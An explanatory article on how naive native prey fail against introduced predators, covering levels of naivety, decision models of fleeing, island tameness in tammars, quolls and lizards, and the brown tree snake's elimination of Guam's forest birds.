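# Naive native species and novel weapons in biological invasions

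## What makes a native species naive, and at which points can it fail?

In invasion biology, naivety is a failure to recognise an enemy or food item, or to respond to it effectively, because of a lack of experience with it. Ecologists have used the idea since at least the 1980s to explain why a predator, plant or disease that does no unusual harm in its home range can do severe damage elsewhere.

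Albatrosses on Gough Island, in the South Atlantic, barely defend themselves against house mice, which sealers brought there early in the nineteenth century. The mice now feed on the flesh of nesting birds, and the birds go on incubating their eggs. In Hakai Magazine's *Hungry Mice Are Attacking and Killing Adult Albatrosses*, the ornithologist Peter Ryan explains that the birds "haven't evolved to have a response". A bird may recover from a small wound, but a large one drives it off the nest and out to sea. *First evidence of mouse predation killing adult great albatrosses* (Connan, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of attacks on Marion Island, where, as on Gough, the mouse is the only introduced mammal. *House Mice are now killing adult Wandering Albatrosses on Marion Island* (Cooper, 2025) reports that eleven Marion nests with an injured adult had a breeding success of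 45%, against 61% across the island. The sample is small, but lower success at nests with an injured adult is unsurprising.

The house mouse is an introduced species on both islands, meaning one that people have moved, on purpose or by accident, to a place it did not reach on its own. Many papers call such species "alien" or "exotic" instead. An invasive species is an introduced species that spreads and does harm, and many introduced species never become invasive.

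The albatross's naivety is evolutionary, because its ancestors never lived with a small mammal that gnaws on sitting birds. An individual animal can also be naive because it has never met a threat that its ancestors knew well, which the literature calls ontogenetic naivety. Martin (2014), in *Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship*, compared wild crayfish from Louisiana with the same species from farms that keep fish out. When he poured in water that had held a largemouth bass, a predator native to the region, the wild crayfish spent about 80% of their time hiding, while the farmed ones did not change their behaviour. He then tethered both kinds along the shores of five lakes for 24 hours, and about 45% of the wild crayfish survived, compared with 15% of the farmed ones. Martin concedes that diet, health and generations of farm breeding may account for part of that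 gap. Still, the farmed crayfish lacked a working defence against bass, even though their ancestors had long lived with this predator.

### The three levels

Early accounts treated naivety as either present or absent. In *Alien predation and the effects of multiple levels of prey naiveté* (2007), Peter Banks and Chris Dickman classified it by the stage of the encounter at which the prey fails, and most later work uses their scheme.

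An animal with level 1 naivety does not recognise the predator, so it does not defend itself. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* reports that bandicoots, small digging marsupials, visit backyards in Tasmania about as often where a dog or cat lives as where neither does, even though more than 25 residents said their pets had killed bandicoots. On the Australian mainland, where dingoes have hunted for thousands of years, bandicoots do avoid dogs. Because level 1 animals lack experience, Sih, Bolnick and colleagues (2010) suggest in *Predator–prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions* that conservationists try to help native prey learn.

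At level 2 the prey recognises the predator but responds in the wrong way. Sih and colleagues cite unpublished work by Sih and two others on New Zealand mudsnails, which hide under rocks or burrow when they smell a crayfish. That works against fish, but crayfish are often under the rocks already. The mudsnail is itself the introduced species here, but a native would fail in the same way. Teaching such an animal that crayfish are dangerous would not help, because it already behaves as though they were. It must learn or evolve a different response, or have a habitat in which the old one works.

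Level 3 prey respond in the right way but are still caught. European water voles have an innate fear of the introduced American mink and retreat into their burrows, but a female mink is slim enough to follow them in. Sih and colleagues class this as an inappropriate response, but it fits level 3 at least as well, since a burrow is a sound refuge from any predator too big to enter it. The line between the two levels is often this blurred. Greater alarm will not help the voles, but keeping mink away will, as will living where mink seldom hunt. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control* (Twining, Lawton and colleagues, 2022) recounts that in Scotland the voles persist only far from established populations of rabbits, the mink's staple food.

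Ecologists do not agree on which level of naivety is worst. Sih and colleagues point out that predators harm prey both by eating them and by frightening them into giving up feeding and breeding. Prey at level 1, which do not recognise the predator, suffer only the first harm. Prey that respond badly suffer both, which Sih and colleagues call the worst case. In *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World*, Carthey and Blumstein rank the levels the other way round. They rate the outlook as "very poor" for prey that cannot recognise the predator and "poor" for prey that respond wrongly or ineffectively, because prey at level 1 have the most experience still to gain before they go extinct. The two rankings can both be right, since the first is based on the harm prey suffer now and the second on how much experience they still need to become safe. Carthey and Blumstein admit that their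 categories are somewhat subjective.

Carthey and Banks (2014), in *Naïveté in novel ecological interactions*, based a long review on the scheme and added a way to predict the level of naivety. They argue that prey will be more naive the more a newcomer differs from native predators in appearance, behaviour and use of habitat. They also considered an extension, which Carthey and Blumstein describe as a fourth level, for prey that over-respond, for instance by hiding so long that they lose too much feeding time. "Naivety" is an odd word for this, since the animal has noticed the danger and escaped it, but over-responding can still kill. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, modelled prey that flee from a harmless newcomer, such as an ecotourist, that looks like a predator. No animal in the model starves and the newcomer attacks none, but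 more of them die because each needless flight uses up energy reserves, and hungry animals have to feed when real predators are about.

### When old defences carry over

Most prey have some history with some predator, so their naivety depends on whether that history applies to the new one. Researchers usually judge this by predator archetypes, sets of predators similar enough in look, smell or hunting style that prey treat them alike. When black rats reached one island where Pacific rats, also introduced, had lived for about 3,000 years, the local skinks avoided the black rats. *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien* describes the case and reports the original researchers' suggestion that the Pacific rats had "prepared" the skinks.

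Some ecologists define an archetype as all the predators against which a given set of defences works, which makes it true by definition that defences work within an archetype. To predict anything, ecologists have to group predators before seeing which prey survive. Carthey and Blumstein suggest the taxonomic family as a practical proxy for the archetype. Sih and colleagues doubt that relatedness always reflects the differences that matter to prey. They would instead compare predators stage by stage, looking at where and when they hunt, what cues they give off, and which escape tactics work against them.

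They also link naivety to the cues that prey respond to. Some animals take fright only at cues specific to one predator, while others react to general signs of danger, such as chemicals from injured prey or any large moving object. Reacting to general cues causes many false alarms, but it can also alert an animal to predators it has never met. Sih and colleagues expect prey to rely on specific cues where they can easily escape their native predators, or where food is scarce and lies outside the refuges. Prey in these conditions are therefore the most likely to ignore a new predator.

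Cox and Lima (2006), in *Naiveté and an aquatic–terrestrial dichotomy in the effects of introduced predators*, used prey naiveté to explain why introduced predators seem to do more harm in fresh water than on land or in the sea. Continents have exchanged animals repeatedly over geological time, so continental prey are seldom naive toward a new predator, and similar mixing may have protected most marine prey. Land separates lakes and river basins, so fish in one may have no history with the kinds of predator in the next. Oceanic islands are similarly isolated, which makes their prey vulnerable too.

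The evidence for naivety in this argument is largely the pattern of damage. Sih and colleagues note that few studies of introduced predators' impact include any information on how the prey behaved. Prey in a lake also have nowhere to go, so losses in fresh water could be heavy even if the prey were not naive.

Carthey and Blumstein try to combine these ideas by asking what experience a prey species has inherited and what it has gained recently. Their decision tree covers 11 situations. Prey that lost one predator but kept others should retain their defences. Tammar wallabies fit this prediction, since they still respond to mammalian predators on islands with some non-mammalian predator but lost the ability on islands with no predators. Prey that meet a wholly new predator may still recognise it if it resembles an old one, or if it carries a general sign of danger such as the sulphurous smell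 of digested meat or large forward-facing eyes. In seven of the 11 situations the prey can tell the predator's cues from harmless ones, but in several of those seven they may then respond badly. Carthey and Blumstein say that the predictions still need formal testing.

### The decision to flee

Signal detection theory, a body of mathematics about decisions on uncertain evidence, makes part of this precise. Suppose an animal hears a rustle. Let p be the chance, before the rustle, that a predator is present. Let C be the cost of a needless flight, mostly a lost meal, and D the extra loss from ignoring a real predator. The evidence ratio is the probability of such a rustle if a predator is there, divided by its probability if none is. Multiplying that ratio by the prior odds, p/(1 − p), gives the odds that a predator is there now. Flight pays when those odds times D exceed C, so the animal should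 flee when

evidence ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (C/D)

This is the standard rule as given in *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017), but with simpler symbols. If C = 1, D = 1,000 and p = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.1, so the animal should run even from a sound that is ten times more likely when no predator is there. If p is instead 0.00001, as it might be on an island with almost no predators, the threshold is about 100, and the animal should sit still unless the sound is a hundred times more likely with a predator present than without one.

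In Trimmer and colleagues' examples, signal strength follows two overlapping bell curves, centred on 0 when the animal is safe and on 2 when a predator is present, each with a standard deviation of 1. The animal with the threshold of 0.1 flees on 56% of safe occasions and ignores fewer than 2% of predators. The animal with the threshold of 100 almost never flees needlessly, but it ignores about 90% of predators. Each threshold is the best one for the conditions in which that animal's ancestors lived.

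If a predator then becomes common on the island, prey fail to react to nine predators in ten until learning or natural selection lowers the threshold, even if these predators look and sound just like predators elsewhere. If the newcomer's signal is also weaker, centred on 1, the share rises to about 99%. Prey can therefore be naive because their expectations are out of date or because the cues are unfamiliar, and the two effects add up.

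Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih (2019), in *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators*, built a fuller model of this kind. They varied how closely a new predator resembles familiar ones, how common and diverse predators were in the prey's past, and how well the prey can tell danger from safety. As expected, prey respond poorly to predators unlike those they know. A past with more, or more varied, predators can reduce the harm from some new predators, but under some conditions it increases the harm. Prey that evolved where danger was easy to tell from safety can be more vulnerable to a new predator, perhaps because they never needed to react to uncertain signs of danger.

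The conditional result about past predators makes sense once we drop the standard rule's assumption that an animal decides only once. Trimmer and colleagues modelled an animal that must build up reserves to breed, gaining one unit each time it feeds and losing one each time it flees. In this model, the best policy becomes bolder as predators become more common, because fleeing only postpones the meal and the danger will be just as great next time. If the animal also risks death from causes it cannot control, caution first rises and then falls as predators become more common. The shift towards boldness disappears if fleeing does not use up reserves, and it weakens if danger comes and goes. So a past with many predators does not guarantee a wary animal, and the worked numbers above illustrate the logic of one choice rather than forecast what a given species will do.

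### Newcomers can be naive too

An introduced predator has no history with the local prey either, or with the local predators that might eat it. Sih and colleagues therefore distinguish a novelty advantage from a novelty disadvantage. They expect the advantage to go to a predator whose home community works much like the invaded one, except that the invaded one has nothing resembling the predator. Such a predator knows how to deal with the species it meets, none of which know how to deal with it. The famous disasters are a biased sample of introductions, because many introduced predators fail to establish, and some of those may have had the novelty disadvantage.

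An introduced predator can hunt naive prey and be naive prey itself. In experiments reported in *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success*, native clams failed to recognise the crab *Hemigrapsus sanguineus*, a recent arrival that eats them. The crab recognised one of its native predators but defended itself ineffectively. When the researchers tethered crabs in the field for 24 hours, predators ate every *Hemigrapsus*, but only one native blue crab and one green crab, a much older introduction.

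The grey squirrel's decline in Ireland suggests that an invader's naivety can matter across a whole landscape. People introduced the squirrel from North America when the pine marten, a native predator, was largely absent. The marten has since recovered under legal protection. Twining and colleagues calculate that between 2007 and 2019 the marten's range in Ireland grew by 205% and the native red squirrel's by 52%, while the grey squirrel's shrank by 41%. Grey squirrels disappeared from 85% of the 100-square-kilometre map squares they had shared with martens in 2007. The researchers attribute these changes to martens catching the naive greys more easily than the reds, which evolved alongside martens. The maps fit that explanation well, but they show only where the animals live, not how they behave when a marten appears.

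### Poisons, plant chemicals and diseases

Native predators can be naive too. When the toxic cane toad spread through Australia, naive predators made the mistake of attacking it. Freshwater crocodiles declined by up to 77% in places, Twining and colleagues report, while the rakali, a native rodent, learned to eat only the toad's harmless organs. The levels of naivety still apply to predators, but the right response is to avoid eating the toad rather than to flee.

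These points of failure fit plants and diseases less well, because a seedling cannot run from a root toxin and a bird cannot hide from a virus already in its blood. Some plants release chemicals that harm their neighbours, which botanists call allelopathy, and a neighbour with no history of a given chemical may have no tolerance for it. Ecologists use the term novel weapon for a trait of an introduced species, usually a chemical, that harms natives because they have no history with it. Carthey and Banks asked whether a defence can work without recognition, as body armour does, and a plant facing a new toxin depends mostly on defences of that kind. A host's immune system must detect a new pathogen, but the host's survival also depends on how far its body can limit the infection or withstand the damage.

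## Why do animals on islands lose their fear of predators?

Charles Darwin ended the Galápagos chapter in the 1845 edition of his *Journal of Researches* by describing how tame the land birds were. He pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun, and a mockingbird drank from a pitcher he was holding. On Charles Island, which people had colonised about six years earlier, he saw a boy sitting by a well, killing doves and finches with a switch as they came to drink.

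Biologists call this island tameness. Darwin argued in the 1845 edition of his *Journal of Researches* that a lack of predators doesn't explain it, though biologists often credit him with that idea. Birds on the Falkland Islands were tame even though foxes, hawks and owls lived there. The geese nested on islets, apparently to avoid the foxes, yet they let people walk up to them. In Tierra del Fuego, where people had hunted the same species for ages, the geese were wary. Darwin concluded that fear of people is a separate instinct, which a population acquires over generations. He inferred "what havoc the introduction of any new beast of prey must cause" until native instincts adapt.

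### Measuring tameness

Researchers usually measure tameness by flight initiation distance, which is how close a threat can come before an animal flees. A researcher walks towards the animal at a steady pace and notes the distance at which it moves off. The method is cheap and works on almost any animal that runs or flies. But Gavriilidi, De Meester and colleagues (2022) warn in *How to behave when marooned* that the distance also depends on hunger, temperature, how close the animal is to cover and how often it sees people, all of which may differ between islands and the mainland. An animal's response to a walking person may also differ from its response to the predators that matter.

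The broadest comparison, *Island tameness* (Cooper, Pyron and Garland, 2014), compiled published flight distances for 66 lizard species, 25 of them from islands. It included only approaches at a fixed walking speed and excluded populations accustomed to people.

Shared ancestry can distort a comparison like this. If ten island species inherited their tameness from one ancestor, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Tame lineages may also be better at settling on islands. Cooper and colleagues therefore fitted their regressions once with every species treated as independent, and again with two methods that use the lizards' family tree. The regressions that ignored the tree fitted best, meaning that close relatives were hardly more alike in flight distance than distant ones after allowing for body size, approach speed and geography.

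Lizards let people get closer on islands than on the mainland, and closer still on islands farther from the mainland. Among the island species alone, distance from the mainland, body size and approach speed together accounted for about 65% of the variation in how close people could get. Island size made no clear difference.

Mammalian predators rarely reach remote islands, so distance from the mainland is a reasonable proxy for safety, but Cooper and colleagues had no direct measure of predation. Studies that estimate predation give mixed results. Cooper and Pérez-Mellado (2012) compared two sister species of wall lizard in the Balearic Islands. According to Gavriilidi and colleagues' summary, flight distance rose with predation pressure in the Ibiza wall lizard across seven islets, but not in Lilford's wall lizard across nine islets.

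Some island animals are warier than their mainland relatives. *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards* reports that 58% of the whiptail lizards researchers chased on islands in the Gulf of California got away, compared with 14% on the mainland. Gavriilidi and colleagues list this as an exception to the general pattern, along with Norwegian reindeer and Japanese shrikes. The usual explanation is that these islands are unusually dangerous, because of human collectors for the lizards, polar bears for the reindeer and rats for the shrikes. That may be right, but studies in this field seldom measure predation, so it is easy to find a predator that fits the result afterwards.

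### Why caution disappears

Once predators are gone, fleeing and keeping watch still take time away from feeding, so under the detection rule an animal should ignore all but the strongest signs of danger. Natural selection also no longer removes individuals that lack a defence, a change biologists call relaxed selection. Blumstein (2002), in *Moving to suburbia*, expects the most demanding defences to disappear first and undemanding ones to last for many generations.

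Relaxed selection alone may erode fear only slowly. *Rapid evolution in predator-free conservation havens* (Jolly and Phillips, 2020) describes a faster process. Without predators, a population grows until food runs short, and its members then compete mainly with one another. Shy animals that stop to look around lose food to bold ones, so selection works against caution. If this explanation is right, managers could slow the loss of fear by culling or providing extra food, even without letting predators in.

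### What the tammar wallaby lost and kept

Blumstein and his colleagues studied the tammar, a cat-sized wallaby from southern Australia, at four sites with different histories of predation. At Tutanning, on the mainland, tammars have always lived with predators, which now include foxes and cats. Garden Island has had no mammalian predators for about 7,000 years but has pythons and visiting eagles. Kangaroo Island lost its mammalian predators about 9,500 years ago and has resident eagles, though cats and dogs have lived around its settlements since the nineteenth century. The New Zealand tammars descend from animals shipped from Australia about 130 years before the study and have had no significant predators since.

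The researchers tested captive tammars from Kangaroo Island and New Zealand by showing them models or stuffed predators at a window while they fed. The Kangaroo Island animals had presumably never met a fox or cat in the wild, yet when shown one they fed less, watched more and thumped their feet in alarm. Recognition by sight therefore seems to need little experience, and it had persisted through thousands of years without mammalian predators. The New Zealand animals reacted only to the largest model, a thylacine, which is an extinct marsupial predator. Blumstein suggests they had kept only a crude rule that large things are dangerous.

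Neither group reacted to recordings of dingoes or eagles. In another experiment, tammars with no experience of predators fed as readily above predator droppings or urine as above those of a plant-eater. Tammars may always have had to learn the sounds and smells of their predators, so these animals may not have lost an inherited defence. Blumstein thinks learning makes sense for smells, because a fixed aversion would keep an animal away from good feeding places even where no predator lived. A population that depends on learning becomes naive within one generation of losing its predators, but it can recover quickly when they return.

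Tammars in larger groups usually spend less time watching for predators, because each animal is safer in company. Blumstein's team found this habit at both Australian islands and at Tutanning, but not in New Zealand. If the New Zealand tammars lost it in 130 years, the change was fast. But tammars were scarce at that site, so there may have been too few large groups to show the effect. Flight distance changed more widely. Tammars on islands let a person come closer than those at Tutanning, even where eagles or pythons remained.

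### Can one predator preserve the defences against others?

Blumstein explains the tammars' uneven losses by the multipredator hypothesis. Carthey and Blumstein reason that an animal that escapes eagles but ignores foxes will still die young where both hunt, so selection should favour animals that inherit their defences as a package. A single remaining predator can then keep the whole package in use. They therefore predict that prey with some predator left will keep their defences against a missing one.

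The tammars' reactions to predators they could see and their behaviour in groups both fit this well. Running speed in lizards partly fits it. *What Need for Speed?* reports that lizards sprinted fastest on islands with cats or martens, slowest on islands with no predators, and at speeds in between on islands with only other kinds of predator. So the other predators seem to preserve only some of the lizards' speed.

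Loss of fear also depends on whether the remaining predator threatens the species. Western grey kangaroos on the mainland relax in larger groups, as tammars do, but those on Kangaroo Island have lost this habit completely. The same eagles live around both species there, but they threaten an adult kangaroo much less than a tammar.

Harrison, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *Sustained predation pressure may prevent the loss of anti‐predator traits*, compared two fenced reserves in Western Australia with nearby unfenced land. Both reserves protect the woylie, a small hopping marsupial, from foxes and cats. The reserve at Dryandra also contains the chuditch, a native marsupial carnivore about the woylie's size, and woylies there behaved like those outside the fence. The Perup reserve has no mammalian predators. Compared with woylies outside, those at Perup struggled less when handled, ate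 more of the food at feeding stations whether or not the stations smelled of fox, and weighed less, averaging 1,225 grams rather than 1,440.

Harrison and colleagues conclude that a native mammalian predator can help to preserve defences. Predatory birds and reptiles still hunted in both reserves, but the Perup woylies' defences weakened anyway. This suggests that not just any predator is enough, and that the remaining one must hunt somewhat like the missing one. The comparison is limited, however, because there was only one reserve of each kind and the Perup reserve was six years older. Its woylies may also have been lighter simply because of crowding.

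Some defences also persist for reasons that have little to do with other predators. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* describes two species of pitviper that still defend themselves after 11,000 years on Brazilian islands. Some predator may still threaten the snakes, or they may not have had time to lose the behaviour. Or their ancestors may have evolved it under heavy predation, and it does too little harm for selection to remove it. While all three explanations remain open, the multipredator hypothesis is hard to refute, because few islands have no predators at all.

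The geese Darwin described in the Falklands avoided foxes but not people. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, which concerns defences that prey once had, because the geese's ancestors may never have feared people.

### Thirteen generations of quolls

The northern quoll is a spotted, kitten-sized marsupial predator. Science News Explores' *Uh oh! New approach to saving this species imperiled it* recounts how conservationists moved 45 of them to Astell Island, off northern Australia, in 2003 to save the species from the poisonous cane toads then spreading across the mainland. The island had no cats or dingoes, and the quoll population outgrew its food supply within four years.

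Jolly, Webb and Phillips (2018), in *The perils of paradise*, exposed quolls from the island, 13 generations later, and quolls from the mainland to the scents of cats and dingoes. Wild-caught mainland quolls avoided both scents, while island quolls avoided neither. Experience could have explained this difference, since only the mainland animals had met these predators, so the researchers also tested captive-born young from both groups. None had met a predator, yet the mainland young avoided the scents, and Jolly and Phillips report that the island young did not respond to dingo scent. They conclude that the loss of fear was evolutionary.

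Losing their fear in 13 generations would have required strong selection on the quolls. Suppose quolls come in two inherited types, wary and bold, and the bold type rises from 10% to 90% of the population in that time. The ratio of bold to wary animals then grows 81-fold, or about 1.4-fold per generation, so bold quolls must leave about 40% more surviving young than wary ones. That is believable on a crowded island. Chance probably played a smaller part, since 45 founders should have carried most of the common genetic variants, but it can't be ruled out with only one island. Mothers may also affect their young in non-genetic ways, which raising a second generation in captivity would help to rule out.

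Science News' *In a conservation catch-22, efforts to save quolls might endanger them* reports that dingoes and cats killed island quolls that conservationists had released on the mainland, a consequence of the quolls' lost fear of predators.

Some behavioral differences between island and mainland animals persist in captive-born young, but others don't. Gavriilidi and colleagues report that house mice from Gough Island are bolder than mainland American mice, and that the difference persisted in their captive-born young. But when other researchers bred deer mice from a Canadian island, the young did not share their wild parents' unusually low aggression. In marine iguanas on a predator-free Galápagos islet, isolation seems to have limited how much they can learn from experience. They flee earlier after researchers give them reason to, but still too late to escape a real predator.

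### Does tameness explain the extinctions?

*Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* reports that an estimated 95% of the birds and mammals that have died out since 1500 lived on islands, and attributes this largely to tameness making them vulnerable. The figure alone cannot show that tameness was the main cause, because island species differ from mainland ones in many other ways.

The kākāpō, a New Zealand parrot, would be vulnerable to introduced mammals such as stoats even if it recognised them at once. Carthey and Blumstein put its population at 126 and list three traits that expose it to these predators: it cannot fly, it nests on the ground, and its mating calls are easy to locate. Small numbers and slow breeding add to the danger. A species that lays many eggs can withstand losing most of its young for several years while the survivors learn or evolve, but an albatross lays only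 one egg at a time. A bird that lives only on one island, such as Guam, also has no population elsewhere to replace its losses.

*From tameness to wariness* reports that two Menorcan lizards, the native Lilford's wall lizard and the introduced *Scelarcis perspicillata*, do not react to the scent of the island's snakes. The native lizard disappeared from the main island after people brought in new predators, and survives on the surrounding islets. The introduced lizard shares its entire Menorcan range with two of the snakes. Failure to recognise a snake's scent therefore cannot by itself explain why only the native lizard disappeared from the main island. The native species may have had other enemies, and both species may recognise snakes by sight.

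Tameness can also fade in the species that survive. Massaro, Starling-Windhof and colleagues (2008) report in *Introduced Mammalian Predators Induce Behavioural Changes in Parental Care* that New Zealand bellbirds living with introduced mammals have changed how they tend their nests. Wallach, Ramp and colleagues (2022) doubt that naivety usually lasts, but they accept in *Savviness of prey to introduced predators* that isolated island animals are naive at first. Tameness probably does most of its damage during this early period. Whether a species survives it depends heavily on its numbers, how fast it breeds and whether it has anywhere safe to live.

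To weigh these causes properly, biologists would have to compare the wariness, ability to fly, breeding rate and range of extinct and surviving island species. Skeletons and old records can supply some of this information, but nobody measured the dodo's flight initiation distance, an indicator of wariness, before it went extinct.

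## How did the brown tree snake destroy Guam's forest birds?

In 1945 no carnivore hunted at night in the trees of Guam, the largest island in Micronesia. *The Role of Introduced Species in the Degradation of Island Ecosystems* (Fritts and Rodda, 1998) reconstructs a forest where kingfishers ate skinks, large geckos ate smaller ones, and monitor lizards occasionally took eggs. The brown tree snake, *Boiga irregularis*, is a slender, mildly venomous climber from New Guinea, Australia and nearby islands. It arrived soon after 1945, probably in war equipment that the US military shipped from Manus, in the Admiralty Islands. *Guam* (Marshall, 1985) dates the first find to 1947. *The Scientific Bases for Preservation of the Mariana Crow* (National Research Council, 1997) gives 1953, but mentions earlier reports of unidentified snakes near the port.

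The snake spread slowly from the harbour. In 1968 a visiting herpetologist caught one at the island's northern tip, 35 km away, but residents there did not notice snakes until about 1982, by which time they were common. Birds disappeared in the same direction. The south lost most of its birds in the 1950s and 1960s, and in the 1970s government biologists stopped their surveys there because they had no birds left to count.

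Pratt, Bruner and Berrett, in *America's unknown avifauna*, describe visits in 1976 and 1978. In the south they saw a single native songbird, a starling. The northern forests still held good numbers of most native birds in 1976, but by 1978 the three smallest species had declined sharply.

### The first suspects

In 1979, Pratt and his co-authors listed pesticides, habitat destruction, introduced snakes or drongos (aggressive black songbirds), and "excessive atomic or microwave radiation" as possible causes of the birds' decline. They doubted that habitat destruction was the cause, because birds were vanishing from forest that looked undisturbed, while many of the same species were abundant in degraded habitat on the nearby islands of Saipan, Tinian and Rota.

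Pesticides were a plausible cause because the military had sprayed the island heavily with DDT, but Fritts and Rodda point out that no species disappeared from the forests during the heaviest spraying, and that most of the losses came after contamination should have been falling. Wildlife agencies favoured disease, partly because avian malaria had killed many of Hawaii's native birds. When Julie Savidge, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, began studying the losses in 1981, her sponsors expected her to find the germ responsible. Kennedy recounts in *And will birds sing?* that one of her academic advisers asked, "What if it's not disease?"

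Savidge, Sileo and Siegfried (1992), in *Was disease involved in the decimation of Guam's avifauna?*, examined 402 birds, living and dead, for disease between 1982 and 1986. They found no blood parasites in the 260 birds whose blood they checked, and nothing else that could account for the decline.

A survey like this can miss a disease that kills quickly, because the victims vanish before anyone samples them. So Savidge (1986), in *The Role of Disease and Predation in The Decline of Guam's Avifauna*, also placed healthy birds where the last native birds lived. Some came from the US mainland, and others were white-eyes from Saipan, the same species as a small songbird then disappearing from Guam. She left 106 of them exposed to insects and other carriers of disease and shielded another 80. She also gave about a third of the birds a drug that suppresses the immune system, to bring out any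 weak infection. The exposed birds died no more often than the shielded ones. This is much stronger evidence against disease than the survey, since a disease still killing off birds in the northern forests should have killed at least some of the exposed birds.

### The evidence against the snake

Savidge had also published a questionnaire in the local newspaper, and a Chamorro colleague, Herman Muna, took it door to door. About 300 people replied. Many complained of a snake that raided their chicken and pigeon coops at night. The snake was also the only known bird predator on Guam that the neighbouring islands lacked.

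Savidge (1987), in *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake*, first compared the snake's spread with the birds' shrinking ranges, and the two matched well. This match alone would not have proved that the snake was responsible, because a disease brought in through the port could have spread across the island in the same way.

Savidge then tested snake predation by putting live birds in funnel traps, which let a snake in but not out. Snakes attacked these birds heavily where wild birds had declined, and rarely or never where wild birds were stable. *High Nest Predation by Brown Tree Snakes on Guam* (Conry 1988) gives her figures for three northern forest sites, where snakes took 100%, 90% and 72% of the birds. At one site they reached most of the traps within four days. Near an airfield that snakes were just beginning to invade, they took no birds in September 1984, but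 by December they were taking 56%.

Other prey showed the same pattern, which a bird disease would not have caused. Savidge trapped small mammals at sites where people had trapped them before the snake arrived, and caught 94% fewer in field habitats. In savanna, where snakes were rare, small mammals were still abundant.

A caged bird cannot move away, so trap losses may exaggerate the danger to wild birds. But an incubating bird also stays mostly in one place, and Conry measured the survival of wild nests. He chose the Philippine turtle-dove, which the Spanish probably introduced in the late 1700s, because few other wild birds remained common enough to study. In forest, a nest had a 77% chance of surviving each day of incubation and a 93% chance each day after hatching. Each stage lasts about 17 days, so a nest's chance of surviving both is 0.77¹⁷ × 0.93¹⁷, or about 0.3%. Conry attributed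 93% of the losses to snakes, mostly because the nests were empty but undisturbed. He had only 12 forest nests, and no one saw most of the attacks, but the result agrees with Savidge's trap results.

### Why it took so long

Savidge presented her evidence to the American Ornithologists' Union in New York in 1983, when she had done about half her tests. Douglas Pratt, who had listed snakes among the possible causes four years earlier, objected that he had never seen a snake on Guam. She asked whether he had been out at night. According to Kennedy, he told her over dinner that no data would persuade him, though he later apologised and agreed that the snake had contributed. The governor of Guam, Ricardo Bordallo, called snakes "such innocent creatures" and told her to investigate pesticides.

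Marshall wrote soon after the meeting that few in the audience could believe "a mere snake" was so efficient or could become so numerous. A brown tree snake may eat only once every few days, and nobody had ever recorded a snake wiping out a bird species. In the University of Washington's *A Chirp-less Guam Becomes Living Laboratory* (2009), the biologist Haldre Rogers says the idea was "unheard of, even among scientists". Biologists looked first for DDT and avian malaria because both were already known to kill birds.

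Much of the relevant information about the snake was already available. Marshall notes that in Australia the species was well known to eat birds and their eggs. Yet a 1983 monograph on Guam's forest birds misidentified it as the Philippine rat snake. Between 1978 and 1982, snakes climbing into electrical equipment caused power cuts that cost $13 million. Residents knew that the snakes raided their chickens, but farmers bore those losses and engineers handled the power cuts, while the biologists counting birds worked mostly by day.

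The government's bird records go back to 1960, and its wildlife division asked for legal protection for seven bird species in August 1978. Protection came in August 1984, when the last sightings of one of Guam's native songbirds were being recorded. Savidge's 1983 talk came about three decades after the first reports of the snake and roughly two decades after the losses in the south. Earlier recognition might not have saved every species, because no one then had a good way to catch tree snakes, and Savidge spent a year developing a trap that worked. But earlier recognition would have given people time to develop a trap and to start captive breeding before some species were too rare to collect.

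### Counting the losses

Rodda and Savidge (2007), in *Biology and impacts of Pacific island invasive species*, report that the snake eliminated 13 of Guam's 22 native breeding birds, including 10 of the 12 forest birds. The 13 also include three seabirds (a tern, a noddy and a tropicbird) that stopped nesting on the island. The 22 include wetland and shore birds, as well as the megapode, a forest bird that disappeared for other reasons. In 1998, Fritts and Rodda had counted nine forest birds lost to the snake. The Mariana crow, then down to one known pair and fewer than 20 birds, is presumably the tenth.

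Wiles, Bart and colleagues (2003), in *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake*, counted introduced birds as well as native ones. They concluded that snakes had severely affected 22 of the 25 resident species, including 17 of the 18 native ones. Twelve of the 22 had probably stopped breeding on the main island, eight had declined by at least 90% either across the island or in the north, and two remained at reduced numbers.

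Surveys of northern Guam from 1976 to 1998 show how fast the forest birds declined. Along three roadside routes, declines of 90% or more took 8.9 years on average. At one 100-hectare forest site they took 1.6 years, leaving the birds at most a couple of breeding seasons to learn or evolve a defence.

The species that lasted were mainly those able to nest and roost where snakes were uncommon. The island swiftlet survived in a cave where it glues its nests to a ceiling too smooth for snakes to climb. The Micronesian starling survived in an urban area. Species that laid more eggs at a time also lasted longer. So did large birds, but their size seems only to have delayed their disappearance, since an adult too big to swallow can live for years while snakes eat every egg it lays.

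### How much of this was naivety?

Fritts and Rodda conclude that the native species' lack of history with such a predator was probably a major cause of their decline. Their main evidence is that almost every native forest species declined severely or vanished, while no introduced species is known to have died out. This fits naivety, but introduced animals also tend to do well around people, and several of Guam's introduced birds live in towns or grassland, where there are fewer snakes.

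There is very little direct evidence of naivety on Guam. As of 1998, researchers had tested the defences of the island's animals only once, on geckos. When Earl Campbell simulated a predator's approach at night, the native mourning gecko fled 37% of the time and the house gecko, which people probably brought to the island in prehistoric times, fled 76% of the time. The difference is large and in the direction expected if the native gecko is naive. But this did not lead to the mourning gecko's extinction. It still lives all over Guam, at about the same weight per hectare as the house gecko, and may simply be too small to interest any but the youngest snakes.

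No comparable test exists for the birds that disappeared. They may not have recognised snakes at all, which would be level 1 naivety. But most songbirds cannot fly safely in the dark, so even a bird that recognised the snake would have had little chance of escaping, and its eggs would have had no chance. The most useful defence would have been to nest where snakes could not reach. Birds that have long lived with tree snakes may choose safer nest sites, but the National Research Council knew of no research on whether birds in Australia or New Guinea have such defences. It thought those birds might survive mainly because there are fewer snakes there.

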